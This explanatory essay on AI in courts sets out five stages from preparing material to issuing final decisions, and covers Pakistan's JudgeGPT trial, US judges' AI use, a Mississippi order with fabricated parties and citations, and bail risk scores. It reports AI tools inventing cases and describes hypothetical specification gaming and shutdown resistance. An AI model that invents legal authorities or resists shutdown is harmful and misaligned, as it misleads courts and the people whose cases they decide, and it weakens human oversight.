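# From AI that assists judges to AI that replaces them: oversight, assurance and interruption at each stage

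## Five stages between assisting a judge and replacing one

Courts use artificial intelligence (AI) to search case files, draft text and recommend outcomes. In a few settings, AI also produces decisions that take effect with little or no human review. Most current tools are built on a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text to generate text. People who argue about "AI judges" often have different uses in mind, so it helps to begin with what a human judge does.

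### What a judge does, and what software can take over

In an account on Scootle, an Australian library of teaching materials, a judge describes finding the facts after a hearing, stating the relevant legal principles, and applying them to reach a result. PLEA's *The role of judges*, a Canadian guide for the public, adds that judges must give reasons, aloud or in writing. A party who disagrees with the decision can usually appeal to a higher court. According to the New Zealand Ministry of Justice's *The role of New Zealand's courts*, appeals from a District Court go to the High Court or sometimes straight to the Court of Appeal.

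Appeals, though, are a much weaker check on mistakes about what happened than on mistakes about the law. Appeal courts rarely hear evidence, according to course material from The Open University, and tend to rely on the facts that the first court found. Whoever first finds the facts therefore has a good deal of power, and the same would be true of a machine.

Software can take on more of this than it could a few years ago. In *Judge v Robot?* (2018), the Australian law professor Tania Sourdin described how older rule-based systems work. The system asks questions, or draws on data it already holds, until it has a description of the dispute, then applies fixed rules to reach a conclusion. In a simple case it can apply the law and decide the outcome, but its facts are only as accurate as the answers people typed in. An LLM can read the filings themselves and write reasons. *Book Review Tania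 Sourdin (2021) Judges, Technology and Artificial Intelligence* (Ihedioha, 2024) reports that Sourdin's 2021 book still considered coherent written reasons from a machine "probably years away". LLMs now routinely write fluent prose, but the reasons they give can still be wrong.

Other parts of judging are harder to hand over. Sourdin cites the Australian Law Reform Commission, which included intuition and the capacity to assess a decision's social impact in its account of what judging involves. It is debatable how often a small debt claim requires either. Appeal is a safeguard attached to a decision rather than part of making it, and lawmakers can provide or withhold it when a machine decides.

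### Sourdin's three levels

Sourdin sorts court technology into three levels. Supportive technology informs and advises people who deal with the justice system, for example through a website that explains how to bring a claim. Replacement technology takes over work that humans used to do. Disruptive technology changes how judges work and makes very different forms of justice possible, particularly where software that predicts outcomes starts to reshape how cases are decided.

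Sourdin's second level, "replacement", covers much more than replacing the judge. It includes videoconferencing, teleconferencing and email because they can stand in for a courtroom hearing, although a judge who questions a witness by video still makes every decision. A system that did decide cases might belong at the second level or the third.

This is not a problem if the aim is to describe how technology affects a justice system as a whole. *Not a Robot Judge* (Giacalone, 2026), which introduces a handbook on AI in civil disputes, takes a similarly wide view. It argues that the picture of a robot judge is misleading because AI is mostly changing how legal systems work around the people in them. But finer distinctions are needed to establish who decided a particular case.

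Sourdin's book comes closer. As Ihedioha reports, it separates "supportive judge AI", which complements or enhances a judge's decision-making, from "judge AI", which can fully replace a judge. Draft judgments count as supportive. But if a system drafts an entire judgment and a judge signs it after a minute's glance, "supportive" describes how the court hoped the system would be used, and it is far from clear that the judge decided anything.

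### One test and five stages

A better way to sort these cases is by what a human must do before the output binds anyone, which gives five stages. An output binds someone when it changes their legal position, for instance by allowing a creditor to collect part of their wages.

| Stage | What the AI produces | What a human must do before it binds anyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Preparation | Search results, summaries, wording | Decide the case |
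| 2. Recommendation | A proposed outcome or a score | Decide the case, with the proposal in view |
| 3. Sign-off | The whole decision | Approve it |
| 4. Decision open to objection | A decision that takes effect by itself | Nothing; a human looks only if a party objects or appeals |
| 5. Final decision | A decision that takes effect by itself | Nothing, and no human can reopen it on the merits later |

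Preparation and recommendation are *support*, since a human judge still reaches the decision. In the other three stages, which are forms of *replacement*, the system reaches the decision and a human at most approves or reviews it.

A hypothetical debt claim shows how the stages differ. A debt buyer, a company that purchases unpaid debts from lenders, sues someone in Los Angeles for $3,000 on an old credit card. The defendant does not respond, so the company asks the court to rule in its favor on that basis, which is called a default judgment. Many debt cases end this way. Stanford Law School's *Leveraging Technology to Improve Access to LA Courts* describes the usual parties as an institution with a lawyer and an individual without one.

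The company must still support its claim when the defendant does not respond. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) sets out California rules that require the company to show, among other things, that the defendant agreed to the debt, who has owned the debt since the original lender wrote it off, and that the last payment fell within the four years before the company sued. In the invented claim, the complaint gives a payment date inside the four years, but an account statement on page 41 of the file shows that the last payment came four years and two months before the suit. The claim is too late, and the court should refuse it.

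At the preparation stage, the system lists every page that mentions a payment, or drafts a memo on the file. CalMatters reports that attorneys in Riverside County, California, use an AI tool mainly for such research memos. The judge compares the two dates and refuses the judgment. If the system misses page 41, the judge may still find it, because the judge has to work out the answer.

At the recommendation stage, the system checks the legal requirements one at a time, marks the payment date as failed, cites page 41 and proposes refusal. The assistant that Worledge and colleagues built with the Los Angeles court works roughly this way. The judge still decides, but if the system has overlooked the statement and marks the date as satisfied, the judge sees a wrong answer before opening the file.

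From outside, the sign-off stage looks similar to the one before it. The system writes the order, including the amount and the reasons, and places it in a queue with forty others. A judge must approve each order and may refuse, but the process no longer requires a human to work out whether the claim was filed in time.

When a decision is open to objection, the order takes effect as soon as the system issues it. The defendant is notified and has, say, thirty days to object, and a judge sees the file only if they do. Sourdin foresaw such an arrangement for simple cases, in which humans might keep "an appellate or review function only". It is awkward in default cases because it relies on an objection from a defendant who has already failed to answer once, perhaps because the first set of papers went to an old address.

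When the system's decision is final, the order it issues stands. A court might still hear a complaint that the system had no authority over this type of claim, but no human will consider whether the debt was too old.

The last three versions are purely hypothetical for Los Angeles. Lawrence Riff, a supervising judge there, wrote in *Los Angeles Superior Court* (2026) that human judicial officers will always make the court's adjudicative decisions.

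The line between recommendation and sign-off is the most open to dispute. The test is based on what the procedure requires a person to do, and a procedure that requires only approval does not require anyone to reach a decision. A lawyer could fairly object that a judge who signs an order has made it, whoever wrote the first draft, and that sign-off therefore belongs with support. This may well be right about legal responsibility, but the test does not measure that. The test's weakness is that it classifies procedures by their rules and not by what judges do, so a judge who accepts every recommendation unread is still classed at stage 2 despite working at stage 3 in practice.

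### What older scales add

Engineers have long drawn up scales like this. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea equipment remotely. *Automation as alien* (Sheridan, 2014) gives a later version for aviation. At its fourth level the computer recommends one way to do the task, and at the fifth it carries out the recommendation if the human approves. These two levels match the recommendation and sign-off stages almost exactly. At the sixth level the human has a limited time to veto the action, and at the top level the computer chooses, acts and ignores the human.

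Stage 4 fits this scale less neatly, because scales made for pilots have no role for a defendant. Sheridan's scale lets a trained operator, whose job is to watch the machine, veto an action before it happens. In court, objecting is left to a party who may have no lawyer and may not know about the order, which has already taken effect.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user, from an operator who directs everything to an observer whose only control is an emergency off-switch. Its main argument, that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, carries over well to courts. A very capable system can still work at a low level of autonomy if it has to consult its user before each action. Similarly, the same LLM could read the debt file at any of the five stages. A court might be able to move it from recommendation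 to sign-off without changing the software, by changing a rule about what the judge does next.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman rejects one-dimensional scales of automation in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He argues that they lead designers to expect less human control with every gain in automation, when the two can rise together. A surgical robot, for example, is highly automated and gives the surgeon finer control of the cut. Low human control makes sense for an airbag because nobody has time to intervene. Shneiderman notes that in law, medicine and finance there may be time to reflect on a recommendation or consult a colleague.

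The objection is a good one, and the five stages only partly answer it. They are ranked by what a human must do, not by how much work the machine does. A stage 2 system that reads the whole file and takes the judge straight to page 41 may leave the judge in better control than an unaided search would have. Another stage 2 system might give the judge only a score. The stage alone therefore doesn't show how good the human check is.

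### Oversight, assurance and interruption

The vocabulary for that comes largely from AI safety, which studies why AI systems depart from what their designers intended. Ortega and Maini (2018) divided the field's problems into specification, robustness and assurance. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) uses a robot vacuum cleaner to explain the division.

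*Specification* concerns the gap between the intended goal and the goal the system pursues. A vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dirt might puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt for ever. A court could make the same kind of mistake by training a system to match its past orders. If busy judges had let late claims through, the system would learn to do the same.

*Robustness* concerns how a system handles conditions its designers did not anticipate. The vacuum cleaner breaks a vase because there were no vases in its training. A debt system trained on clean typed statements may misread a date on a blurred scan.

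*Assurance* concerns whether people can understand the system and keep control of it, including whether they can switch it off safely. *Safe Machine Learning*, a workshop outline from the machine-learning conference ICLR, describes assurance as monitoring, understanding and controlling a system before and during operation.

That last category is too broad for courts. It covers watching the system, showing that it works and being able to stop it. In a court, these may fall to a judge, a team of testers and an administrator respectively, so separate terms are useful.

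*Oversight* is a human's power and practical ability to notice and correct a wrong output, and the power is worth little without the ability. *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024) gives the example of a nurse who overrides a model that has ruled a patient ineligible for emergency care. The nurse can do this by drawing on other sources, namely the patient's medical history and the patient's own account of the symptoms. In a default case the defendant has given no account, so the reviewer can check the machine's output only against the claimant's papers, the same papers the machine read. Oversight also depends on training and working conditions, so a court has to consider how to train its reviewers. A policy brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the same threefold division of AI safety but sets aside the question of operator training as outside the technical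 field.

*Assurance*, in the narrower sense that courts need, is evidence, gathered before and during use, that a system decides well enough for its role. How well it must decide depends on that role. A tool that finds the right page nine times in ten may help a judge who reads the file anyway, but the same error rate would be more serious in a system whose orders take effect unread.

*Interruption* means halting a system in use and dealing with the cases that are pending or already decided. AI safety researchers have mostly studied the halting. MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), for example, announced work on agents that do not resist shutdown. For a court, halting a system may be easier than taking over its work and correcting its errors. Sheridan warns that people who take over from a machine need time to work out what went wrong, sometimes much longer than its designers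 expected. A court would also have to find every defendant whose late claim went through before anyone noticed.

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* states that higher levels of autonomy demand correspondingly more rigorous controls. It leaves open the main question for courts, which is what must replace human checks as they shrink. At the preparation stage, the judge still has to reach an answer, and this is the protection against the date on page 41 going unseen. At the final stage no judge does this, so the defendant depends on what the court learned about the system before switching it on, and on whether the court can still detect the error, stop the system and undo the order.

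## AI that finds, summarises and words material for the judge

At the preparation stage, a judge asks an AI system for material and then decides the case. How much control the judge keeps depends on how much of the material the judge can check and how long checking takes. The largest test so far took place in Pakistan, where Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash built an assistant called JudgeGPT with the judiciary and tested it on trial judges (*Courts of Tomorrow*, 2026).

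### From a question to a checked answer

JudgeGPT has an ordinary chatbot interface and runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models. Its library contains 943 Pakistani statutes and 128,292 court rulings, the oldest from 1900. The researchers split every document into passages of about 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Neighbouring passages overlap slightly so that text near a split keeps some of its context.

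Suppose a judge asks whether a part payment gives a creditor more time to sue. The system picks search terms from the question and ranks passages with BM25, a standard keyword method. It sends the question and the ten highest-ranked passages to the language model, with a standing instruction to cite only cases it has received. The model writes an answer with footnotes, and the judge can click on each footnote to read the cited passage. Engineers call this design retrieval-augmented generation.

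A keyword search favours passages that share words with the question, so a ruling that settles the point in different language may rank too low to be passed to the model. The model also draws on its original training, and it may still invent cases when instructed not to, though less often. A footnote can also cite a real ruling that doesn't support the sentence it follows. A judge can catch invented or misread cases by checking the footnotes, but this won't reveal a ruling that the search missed.

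Some uses take much less work to check than others. A judge who asks the tool to rewrite a clumsy paragraph already knows what the paragraph should say, and can compare the two versions side by side to spot a changed date or a missing "not". When the judge asks an open legal question, there is no original to compare the answer with. The judge has to read the cited rulings, find out whether later ones changed the law, and look for authorities the answer left out, which is most of the research the tool was supposed to save.

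Mehmood and colleagues count summaries among the low-risk uses, which seems to understate the risk a little. A judge can quickly trace each statement in a summary back to the file, but omissions are harder to detect. If a summary of the Los Angeles debt file leaves out the account statement on page 41, the judge will find out only by reading the file.

### The trial in Pakistan

Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and its courts had 2.26 million pending cases in 2024. The trial enrolled 1,559 judges, about half of the country's trial judges, who had all volunteered and came from 118 district courts. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups and made the first larger at the request of the judicial academy running the courses.

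| Group | Judges | Access to JudgeGPT | Course | Logins, compared with control | Prompts, compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT in judicial work | +56 | +212 |
| Generic training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law in general | +10 | +25 |
| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law in general | – | – |

The targeted course was six 90-minute evening lectures over three weeks. In the assignments, judges practised research, summarising and drafting, and repeatedly checked the output against its sources. As the table shows, access without this course led to little use.

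The course also changed what judges asked the tool to do. Compared with judges who had the tool and the generic course, they made more requests to improve or summarise text and fewer open-ended legal queries. Their teachers had warned them that questions not tied to a specific statute or precedent were especially likely to produce invented answers.

Mehmood and colleagues also used the chat logs to see how much of the judging the judges handed over. In nearly 60 percent of prompts, judges asked for an explanation of law, procedure or a legal concept. In about a fifth, they had already reached a conclusion and wanted help wording it. In another fifth, they asked the tool to assess the right decision, supply the reasoning, or write an order with little input from them. These last requests go beyond preparation, because a judge who asks which side should win is asking for a recommendation. Judges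 can use the same chat window for both preparation and recommendations.

The result that drew most attention concerns the number of cases resolved. Pakistan's court statistics cover districts, not individual judges, so the researchers could not compare the three groups directly. Instead, they calculated the share of each district's judges whom they had assigned to JudgeGPT with targeted training in March 2024. They then tested whether districts with a larger share resolved more cases in 2024, relative to their own earlier years. Their model implies that raising the share from zero to 100 percent would add about 9,239 resolved cases per district per year. The median share was around 20 percent, which gives

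0.20 × 9,239 ≈ 1,848 additional cases a year,

or 6.3 percent of the district average of about 29,200. At the 25th percentile, where the share was 6.7 percent, the gain comes to about 616 cases.

This figure warrants some caution because, although the tool was randomly assigned among volunteers, the number of judges who volunteered in each district was not random. Mehmood and colleagues partly address this by showing that the districts were similar beforehand and that their trends had not been diverging.

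The size of the effect is also surprising. If the treated fifth of judges would normally resolve a fifth of the cases, they must have resolved nearly a third more than usual to produce the district's gain. Yet trained judges logged in fewer than 60 times on average over 40 weeks, or about three times a fortnight, and did not report working longer hours. The gain may be real, but the evidence for it comes from a single year of court records after the tool arrived.

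The court records also can't be used to work out what effect the tool would have had without the training. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* concludes that most of the gains disappear without it. That is true of how much judges used the tool, but nobody knows whether it is true of resolved cases, because the records end in December 2024 and the generic-training group took its course in early 2025. The article makes a better point when it notes that JudgeGPT ran on GPT-4, which newer models have long overtaken, so a similar tool built today might help more. Judges might also check such a tool less, since automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, could well grow as visible mistakes become rarer.

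### What appeal rates can show about quality

Mehmood and colleagues mainly use appeals to check whether resolving more cases led to more wrong decisions. There were about 19 appeals for every 1,000 resolved cases. Where the share of trained judges was 20 percentage points higher, the appeal rate was lower by about 0.15 per 1,000, which is less than 1 percent of the rate. This difference is not statistically significant under the strictest corrections, so the safer reading is that appeals did not rise.

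The stable appeal rate is reassuring only if people harmed by wrong decisions appeal more often than other parties. Suppose that 5 percent of the 1,848 extra decisions, or about 92, were wrong. If half of the people harmed appealed, the district's appeal rate would rise by more than 1 per 1,000, and the study would very probably have detected the increase. If they appealed no more often than anyone else, the rate would not change. A stable rate is therefore decent evidence against there being many errors that losing parties recognised and could afford to fight, but poor evidence about errors they did not notice.

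The measure has other limits. It counts appeals to another judge in the same district court, but not appeals to a High Court. It also counts appeals whether or not they succeed, and Mehmood and colleagues expect to wait several years for meaningful data on reversals. The measure would be close to useless in default cases like the one in Los Angeles, where the defendant never answered the claim.

The researchers also examined about 4,000 judgments that judges had submitted through the courses. Software for detecting AI-written text flagged a larger share of the treated judges' writing, but length and readability hardly changed. A language model compared each judge's earlier and later judgments without being told which was which. It rated the later one better in about 59 percent of comparisons for judges with targeted training, against 42 percent in the control group, although one of the paper's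 tests could not rule out an effect of zero. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model's choices 71 percent of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other.

That makes the model a reasonable substitute for a lawyer reading the same two texts. But the comparison covers only the judgments, not the evidence behind them, so a clear, well-organised judgment could score very well even if it gave the wrong date for the last payment.

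### How common such use is among US federal judges

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of a random sample of 502 US federal judges, of whom 112 responded. Just over 60 percent of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4 percent did so weekly or daily. Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) emphasises the first figure, but the second better describes how far AI has entered judges' ordinary work.

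Even these figures are uncertain, because judges interested in AI may have been more or less likely than others to respond. Fifteen judges also gave inconsistent answers, reporting that they used particular tools but saying elsewhere in the survey that they did not use AI in their work.

Legal research was the most common use, at 30 percent of judges, followed by reviewing documents at 15.5 percent. Only 1.8 percent, or two judges, used AI to draft documents for filing in a case, and the same number said they used it to "make decisions". American judges thus mostly use AI for the kind of task that takes the most work to check. But they favour tools from legal publishers over general chatbots. Those tools can draw on a real collection of cases, which makes invented citations less likely, though Jaitley and colleagues note that errors such as a misstated ruling are harder to eliminate.

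One judge described a law clerk who finished a research memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. The AI's memo cited 11 cases, 10 of which were fake. The judge did not know which tool the clerk had used.

Clerks do much of a judge's research and drafting, so their use of AI also matters. Judges reported more AI use by their staff than by themselves, and some did not know whether their staff used it. About a quarter had no official policy on AI use, and 20.4 percent formally prohibited it. More than 60 percent said their court's administration had not offered them AI training or were not sure whether it had. In Pakistan, training moved judges towards the safer tasks.

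### Judge Wingate's orders

On July 20, 2025, the federal judge Henry Wingate issued an order temporarily blocking a Mississippi law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs in public schools and colleges. According to the later appeal ruling, as reported in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026), the order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case and two officials whom nobody had sued in the roles it gave them. It attributed to the law four phrases that do not appear in it, including "critical race theory". It also cited declarations from four people who are absent from the record and may not exist.

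On July 22 the state's lawyers asked the court to clarify the order. The next day Wingate replaced it with a corrected version that carried the original date, and took the first one off the public docket. By July 30, The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a blog written mostly by law professors, had relayed a news report that the new version still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, a supposed 1974 appeal decision that does not exist.

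Finding out how this had happened took longer. ABA Journal's *After second federal judge withdraws error-riddled ruling, litigants seek explanation* reports that the state asked Wingate to explain the errors and put the original order back on the docket. On August 1 he refused, calling the errors clerical and writing that "no further explanation is warranted", according to ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*. Outsiders suspected AI. In Mississippi Today's *Did federal judge use AI to write order?*, Ben Cooper, a law professor at the University of Mississippi, called plausible but unreal details the "hallmark" of AI use, but said he could not prove AI had been used and doubted that anyone could.

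Judge Wingate admitted the use of AI only after Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to him. In a letter of October 21, three months after the order, Wingate (2025) stated that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search and writing tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to pull together public information from the docket. He said an early draft had then been docketed by mistake, without the usual review and citation checking, and blamed "a lapse in human oversight".

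Press accounts went a little further than the letter. Route Fifty's *Federal judge in Mississippi admits staff used AI to draft inaccurate order* (2025), for example, reports that the clerk used AI to "compose" the order. The letter includes neither the clerk's prompts nor Perplexity's output, so it does not establish which errors came from the software and which from the clerk. It also does not explain the *Cousins* citation. An unreviewed draft could explain why the first order cited a fake case, but hardly why the corrected order cited it again.

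Wingate issued a longer-lasting injunction against the law in August 2025, and the state appealed. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Mississippi, told both sides to come prepared to argue whether another judge should take over. At the hearing on August 31, 2026, the plaintiffs' lawyer, Rob McDuff, conceded that the errors were serious but argued that it was "not as if AI told Judge Wingate to grant" the order (Vance and Bose, 2026, *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban*). He maintained that Wingate had made his decision before the AI draft existed (Star Herald, *State argues Fifth Circuit should remand Mississippi's anti-DEI law case*).

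If McDuff was right, the judge made the decision and the software helped with the wording, which is AI use at the preparation stage. The point is fair, but an appeal court would struggle to confirm it, because it can judge a decision only by the reasons and the record. Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* reports that one of the appeal judges asked whether the court could be confident that made-up citations had not affected the outcome. When an order cites witnesses who may not exist, it is hard to know what the judge would have concluded without them.

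On October 22, 2026, the Fifth Circuit set aside the August 2025 injunction and sent the case to a different judge, a step it called extraordinary. Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, quotes the opinion, which called the proceedings "a botch job, to say the least". The court imposed no sanction and did not decide whether the law is constitutional. It relied only partly on the AI errors, and also found that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedent. ABC News' *Mississippi DEI ban can go into full effect after Fifth Circuit reversal* (2026) reports that the blocked parts of the law would stay blocked until the deadline for seeking a rehearing had passed or the court had refused one.

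The court withdrew the worst errors within three days and explained them after three months. After fifteen months, the case went to another judge. The appeal judges could examine the original order only because the state had attached a copy to a later motion, and they called themselves "grateful" and "lucky" that it had.

### The checks that remain

Wingate now has a second law clerk independently review every draft before it reaches him. His staff also print each cited case from Westlaw, a legal database, and attach it to the final draft. They cannot print a case that does not exist, so this should stop another *Cousins*. It is less clear that it would have stopped the first order, because that draft reached the docket without passing through the several levels of review the chambers already had.

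Printing the citations also doesn't help the judge find material that the AI left out. To find it, the judge or a clerk has to read the file or search the law independently, at least in part. Mehmood and colleagues report that the Supreme Court of Pakistan has told judges who use JudgeGPT to verify its references, but that check doesn't cover omissions either.

In Mississippi, people outside the judge's chambers caught the errors. The state's lawyers knew who the parties were, had read the statute, and had good reason to check the order line by line. Journalists then found errors that the correction had missed. In a $3,000 default judgment in Los Angeles, the defendant has not responded, the debt buyer has won and has no reason to object, and no reporter is likely to look. That leaves whoever opens the file, either the judge or a member of the court's staff, to catch any errors.

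## AI that recommends an outcome

At the recommendation stage, a judge still decides the case but sees a proposed answer first. How much this helps depends on which proposals the judge accepts and which they override. Most of the evidence comes from American criminal courts, where judges have used risk scores in bail decisions for years. The assistant that Stanford researchers built with the Los Angeles court is much newer. A reader can check its recommendations against the case file, which nobody can do with a prediction such as a risk score.

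### From a criminal record to a recommendation

Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant may go home to await trial or must first pay cash bail. Dozens of US jurisdictions give judges the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) to help with this decision. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) lists the PSA's nine inputs as the defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history. The PSA scores the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new offence, each from 1 to 6, and gives a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent offence.

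Most of these tools use fairly old statistics, though people often call them AI. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk assessment and judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report that the PSA's weights appear to come from logistic regression, a standard way to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The designers rounded the results to whole numbers to make the points easy to add up.

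Jurisdictions all calculate the scores the same way, but each has its own formula for turning them into advice on release, bail and supervision. The formula reflects local resources and how much risk officials will tolerate, so two counties can give opposite advice about people with identical scores. The judge receives a printout or computer file with the scores, the nine inputs, the past events behind them, and the recommendation.

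The predictions are better than chance but far from reliable. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools that found "area under the curve" values between 0.64 and 0.73. This value is the probability that a tool gives a higher score to a random person who went on to offend or miss court than to a random person who did not. A coin toss would achieve 0.5. The tools rank roughly three in ten of these pairs in the wrong order.

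Some judges also use risk scores at sentencing. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court reviewed a six-year sentence from a judge who had used COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. ABA Journal's *Judged by an Algorithm* recounts that the court found no violation of the defendant's right to due process, and that the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017. The ruling allows Wisconsin judges to consider risk scores, but it did not settle whether the scores improve their decisions.

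### How often judges follow the score

A judge who agrees with a recommendation might have made the same decision without it. Researchers have to withhold the recommendation in some cases to find out whether it influences decisions. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, as the first to do this with risk scores in a real court. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 cases from that trial in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*. Imai and colleagues later reported a similar trial of 9,855 cases in four Utah counties.

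| Share of cases | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Judge did not see the PSA, decision matched it anyway | 69.9% | 42.3% |
| Judge saw the PSA, decision matched it | 75.5% | 48.3% |
| Judge saw the PSA and was more lenient | 17.1% | 5.6% |
| Judge saw the PSA and was harsher | 7.4% | 46.1% |

Seeing the PSA raised agreement with its recommendation by about six percentage points in both places. In the Dane County trial, the judge agreed with the recommendation 75.5 percent of the time when shown the PSA and 70 percent of the time when the researchers withheld it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report the 70 percent figure as the rate for judges who saw it.

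In Utah, the PSA recommended release in roughly two-thirds of cases, and judges who saw that advice still set cash bail in more than 70 percent of them. These judges decided without a hearing, based on the charges, a short sworn statement from the police, and whatever criminal history they chose to look up, so their overrides can't reflect anything the defendant said in court.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had modest effects at most, and that the evidence does not suggest judges rely on them too heavily. They cite a Virginia study in which the recommendations' influence declined over time. That seems right on average, but the effect on close cases can still be large. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases with and without a recommendation to the judge. In marginal cases, lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions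 by 30 to 40 percent.

Albright argues that a recommendation changes the consequences judges expect from certain decisions. For instance, a judge who releases someone on the tool's advice may expect less blame if the person offends. Elections seem to matter too. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that, just before the vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

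The trials may also give a wrong estimate of what would happen if a court used the PSA in every case. Raji and Liu (2025) point out in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that only one judge took part in Dane County. That judge saw the score only in even-numbered cases, and someone who sees a score half the time may ignore it for the sake of consistency. Raji and Liu also model judges who become less attentive as they see more high-risk warnings or watch the tool make mistakes. If judges behave in any of these ways, a score's influence depends partly on the trial's design.

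### Whether overrides help

Grading a bail decision requires knowing what the defendant would have done if released, which nobody can observe for people who stayed in jail. The Dane County trial partly avoids this problem because the cases with and without a PSA report were otherwise alike. Ben-Michael and colleagues could therefore estimate the difference in error rates between the two groups, though not the rates themselves, and they found no significant difference. Following the PSA automatically would have led to worse decisions than the judge's, mainly because of needless cash bail. A language model deciding alone also did worse than the judge, but the test dates from 2024 and is weak evidence about current models.

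Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, reached a much less favorable conclusion about judges. They studied 62 bail judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city that has its own risk tool. The judges overrode 12 percent of recommendations to release and 54 percent of recommendations to detain.

For each judge, the researchers calculated what share of defendants the judge released and how many of them later missed court or were arrested again. They then estimated how many would have done so if the court had released the same share strictly in order of score, lowest first. Keeping the release rate the same means a judge does not look worse merely for being lenient.

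This still requires an estimate of how the detained defendants would have behaved. The court assigned judges to cases almost at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. The researchers plotted misconduct against release rates across judges and extended the line to the point where a judge would release everyone.

On this measure, 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm. The misconduct rate among the people they released was 15.9 percent, compared with an estimated 14.7 percent if everybody had been released. An estimated 69 percent of judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random, but the standard error is 14 points, so the true share could be much lower or higher.

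These results conflict less with the Dane County results than they seem to. In Dane County, the PSA recommended cash bail in about 36 percent of cases, whereas the judge imposed it in 25 percent when deciding without the PSA. A stricter rule will usually produce more needless bail, even if it ranks defendants well. Angelova and colleagues removed differences in strictness and tested only the ranking. They also studied a different tool, and the single judge in Dane County may have been unusually good.

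The remaining 10 percent, or about six judges, beat the algorithm. They differed from the weaker judges in how they used the information in the report that did not go into the score, such as the description of the charge and notes from court officers. Both groups overrode the algorithm at similar rates and made similar use of the facts that did go into the score.

Weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicts misconduct well. They were also more likely to release people who were charged with violence against an adult or whose report listed an aggravating factor, both of which do predict misconduct. News of other cases also affected them. After police arrested a different defendant on pretrial release for a serious violent crime, weaker judges' release rates in unrelated cases fell by 5.6 percentage points,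 while the better judges' rates barely changed.

It's less clear that better prediction explains all of the better judges' success. They set monetary bail less often and ordered supervision or drug and alcohol conditions more often. If those measures work, some of the judges' success comes from changing what defendants did after release. Angelova and colleagues rightly call their evidence on the causes suggestive.

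A court would struggle to pick these judges out in advance. Years of experience, a law degree and time as a prosecutor did not predict who would do well, though former police officers were less likely to be in the better group. Past performance helped predict later performance, but the estimates for individual judges were too noisy to identify most of them reliably.

Other research gives little reason to trust overrides in general. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) cites evidence from several US jurisdictions that judges often override release recommendations to detain people. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that judges in Kentucky ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Officials had introduced the tool as a bail reform, but it widened racial disparities in release.

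Even a perfect risk score would leave out something the judge needs. It estimates what will happen if the judge releases the defendant, but not how much cash bail would change that. Suppose two defendants each have a 30 percent chance of a new arrest if released. Cash bail would reduce it to 28 percent for one and to 10 percent for the other. If a new arrest has a cost of 1 and imposing bail has a cost of *c*, bail is worthwhile only when

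(risk if released) − (risk with bail) > *c*.

With *c* at 0.1, bail makes sense for the second defendant (0.20 > 0.1) but not for the first (0.02 < 0.1), although both have the same risk score. Imai and colleagues develop this idea into a triage score, which can also count the regret of imposing bail on someone who would have stayed out of trouble anyway. They applied the framework to the Utah trial and found that whether judges did better with the PSA depended on the weights. The more harm one attributes to cash bail, the better the PSA looks, because judges who were shown the PSA imposed bail less often.

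### The default judgment assistant in Los Angeles

A default judgment requires no forecast, because whether a debt buyer has met the legal requirements depends on papers already in the file. The difficulty is finding time to read them. Defendants respond in only 6 percent of the Los Angeles court's debt collection cases, and the court sends as many as 30,000 debt collection requests a year to its staff for review. Worledge and colleagues estimate that the court's research attorneys spend about four minutes on each request and must check more than a dozen requirements in that time. Files in the study's sample averaged about 55 pages.

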